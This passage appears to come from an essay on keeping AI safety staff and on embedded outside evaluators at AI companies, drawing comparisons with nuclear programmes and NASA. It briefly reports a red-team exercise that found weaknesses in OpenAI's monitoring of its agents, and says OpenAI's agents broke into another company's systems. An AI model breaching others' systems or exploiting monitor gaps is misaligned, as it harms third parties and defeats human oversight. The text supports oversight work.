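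NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) described the programme as much more restrictive than the "employee level" access Altman had promised. In the text reposted by Head Topics, Sydney Von Arx of the research group Nightingale said that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee without prior approval contacts Apollo, its assessors must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that assessors could ask to speak to more people and that it expected to deepen the relationships.

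Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praised the choice of assessors. He thought the programme plausibly met the White House commitment but fell short of Altman's stronger pledge. The restriction on conversations matters for retention as well as oversight, because a worried employee who can't talk to an assessor without her employer knowing has one less reason to stay and try to fix the problem.

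Outsiders with access have already made useful discoveries. According to METR, one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, another non-profit, spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's system for monitoring its own AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities. METR published an account of the exercise in October, before OpenAI announced its wider programme. It also published reviews of two sections of Anthropic's August risk report.

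The main benefit for retention may be that people like Joe Benton can leave a company and keep working on their subject. But if a company could end an evaluator's access at any time, it would still control whether the work continues, so these jobs need longer access agreements as well as stable funding.

Independence also depends on who pays. Anthropic pays Accenture directly for its evaluation work, and the two already had a joint business group. Several evaluators published an open letter arguing that an embedded evaluator shouldn't have other significant business with the company it assesses. Separate funding would answer that objection, but it would make non-profits depend more on donors. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* lists cooling-off periods among its protocols. These usually delay moves between an organisation and its overseers. They can prevent conflicts of interest,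 but they narrow the career options that attract people to evaluation.

### When departures help

Most of these remedies aim to reduce departures, but the best departure rate is probably not zero, because people who leave can spread what they know. Production plants in the nuclear complex recruited experienced workers from other sites that were closing, such as Rocky Flats. The Defense Science Board found that many people working on nuclear terrorism and weapons proliferation had come from the warhead programme. It wanted staff to be able to move more easily between these fields, but worried that the warhead programme could no longer supply enough people. People who leave an AI safety team can likewise strengthen a regulator or a non-profit, as long as enough experienced people remain to train their successors and the leavers don't all go to work on making models more capable.

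A resignation can also warn the public or put pressure on an employer. Amodei made his pledge four days after Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic drew worldwide attention. The timing suggests that public departures may have contributed to the pledge, but AI leaders also had another reason to act, because OpenAI's agents had broken into another company's systems that summer. Someone can resign from a job only once, though, and afterwards she can no longer see what the company is doing or object in its meetings. Staff who can speak safely while employed can warn people repeatedly, and they can still resign if nobody listens.

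People who stay for decades may become too comfortable with old assumptions or too loyal to colleagues. A newcomer might question the foam strikes that everyone else at NASA had come to regard as normal. But inexperience carried risks too, as the confusion among Air Force weapons crews showed. An organisation can get a fresh view without pushing out its veterans. The nuclear laboratories could have two separate teams check the same warhead, and an AI company can give outsiders enough access to challenge its experts.

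Better pay and more secure jobs may also keep the wrong people. In Gailmard and Patty's model, officials who care only about money leave because they can earn more elsewhere. If the government matched outside pay, they would have no reason to leave and still no reason to become experts. An employer can reduce this problem by offering long contracts only to people who have shown they can do the work, and by giving them influence as well as money. It would then have to deny long contracts to those who fall short, even when it is short of staff.
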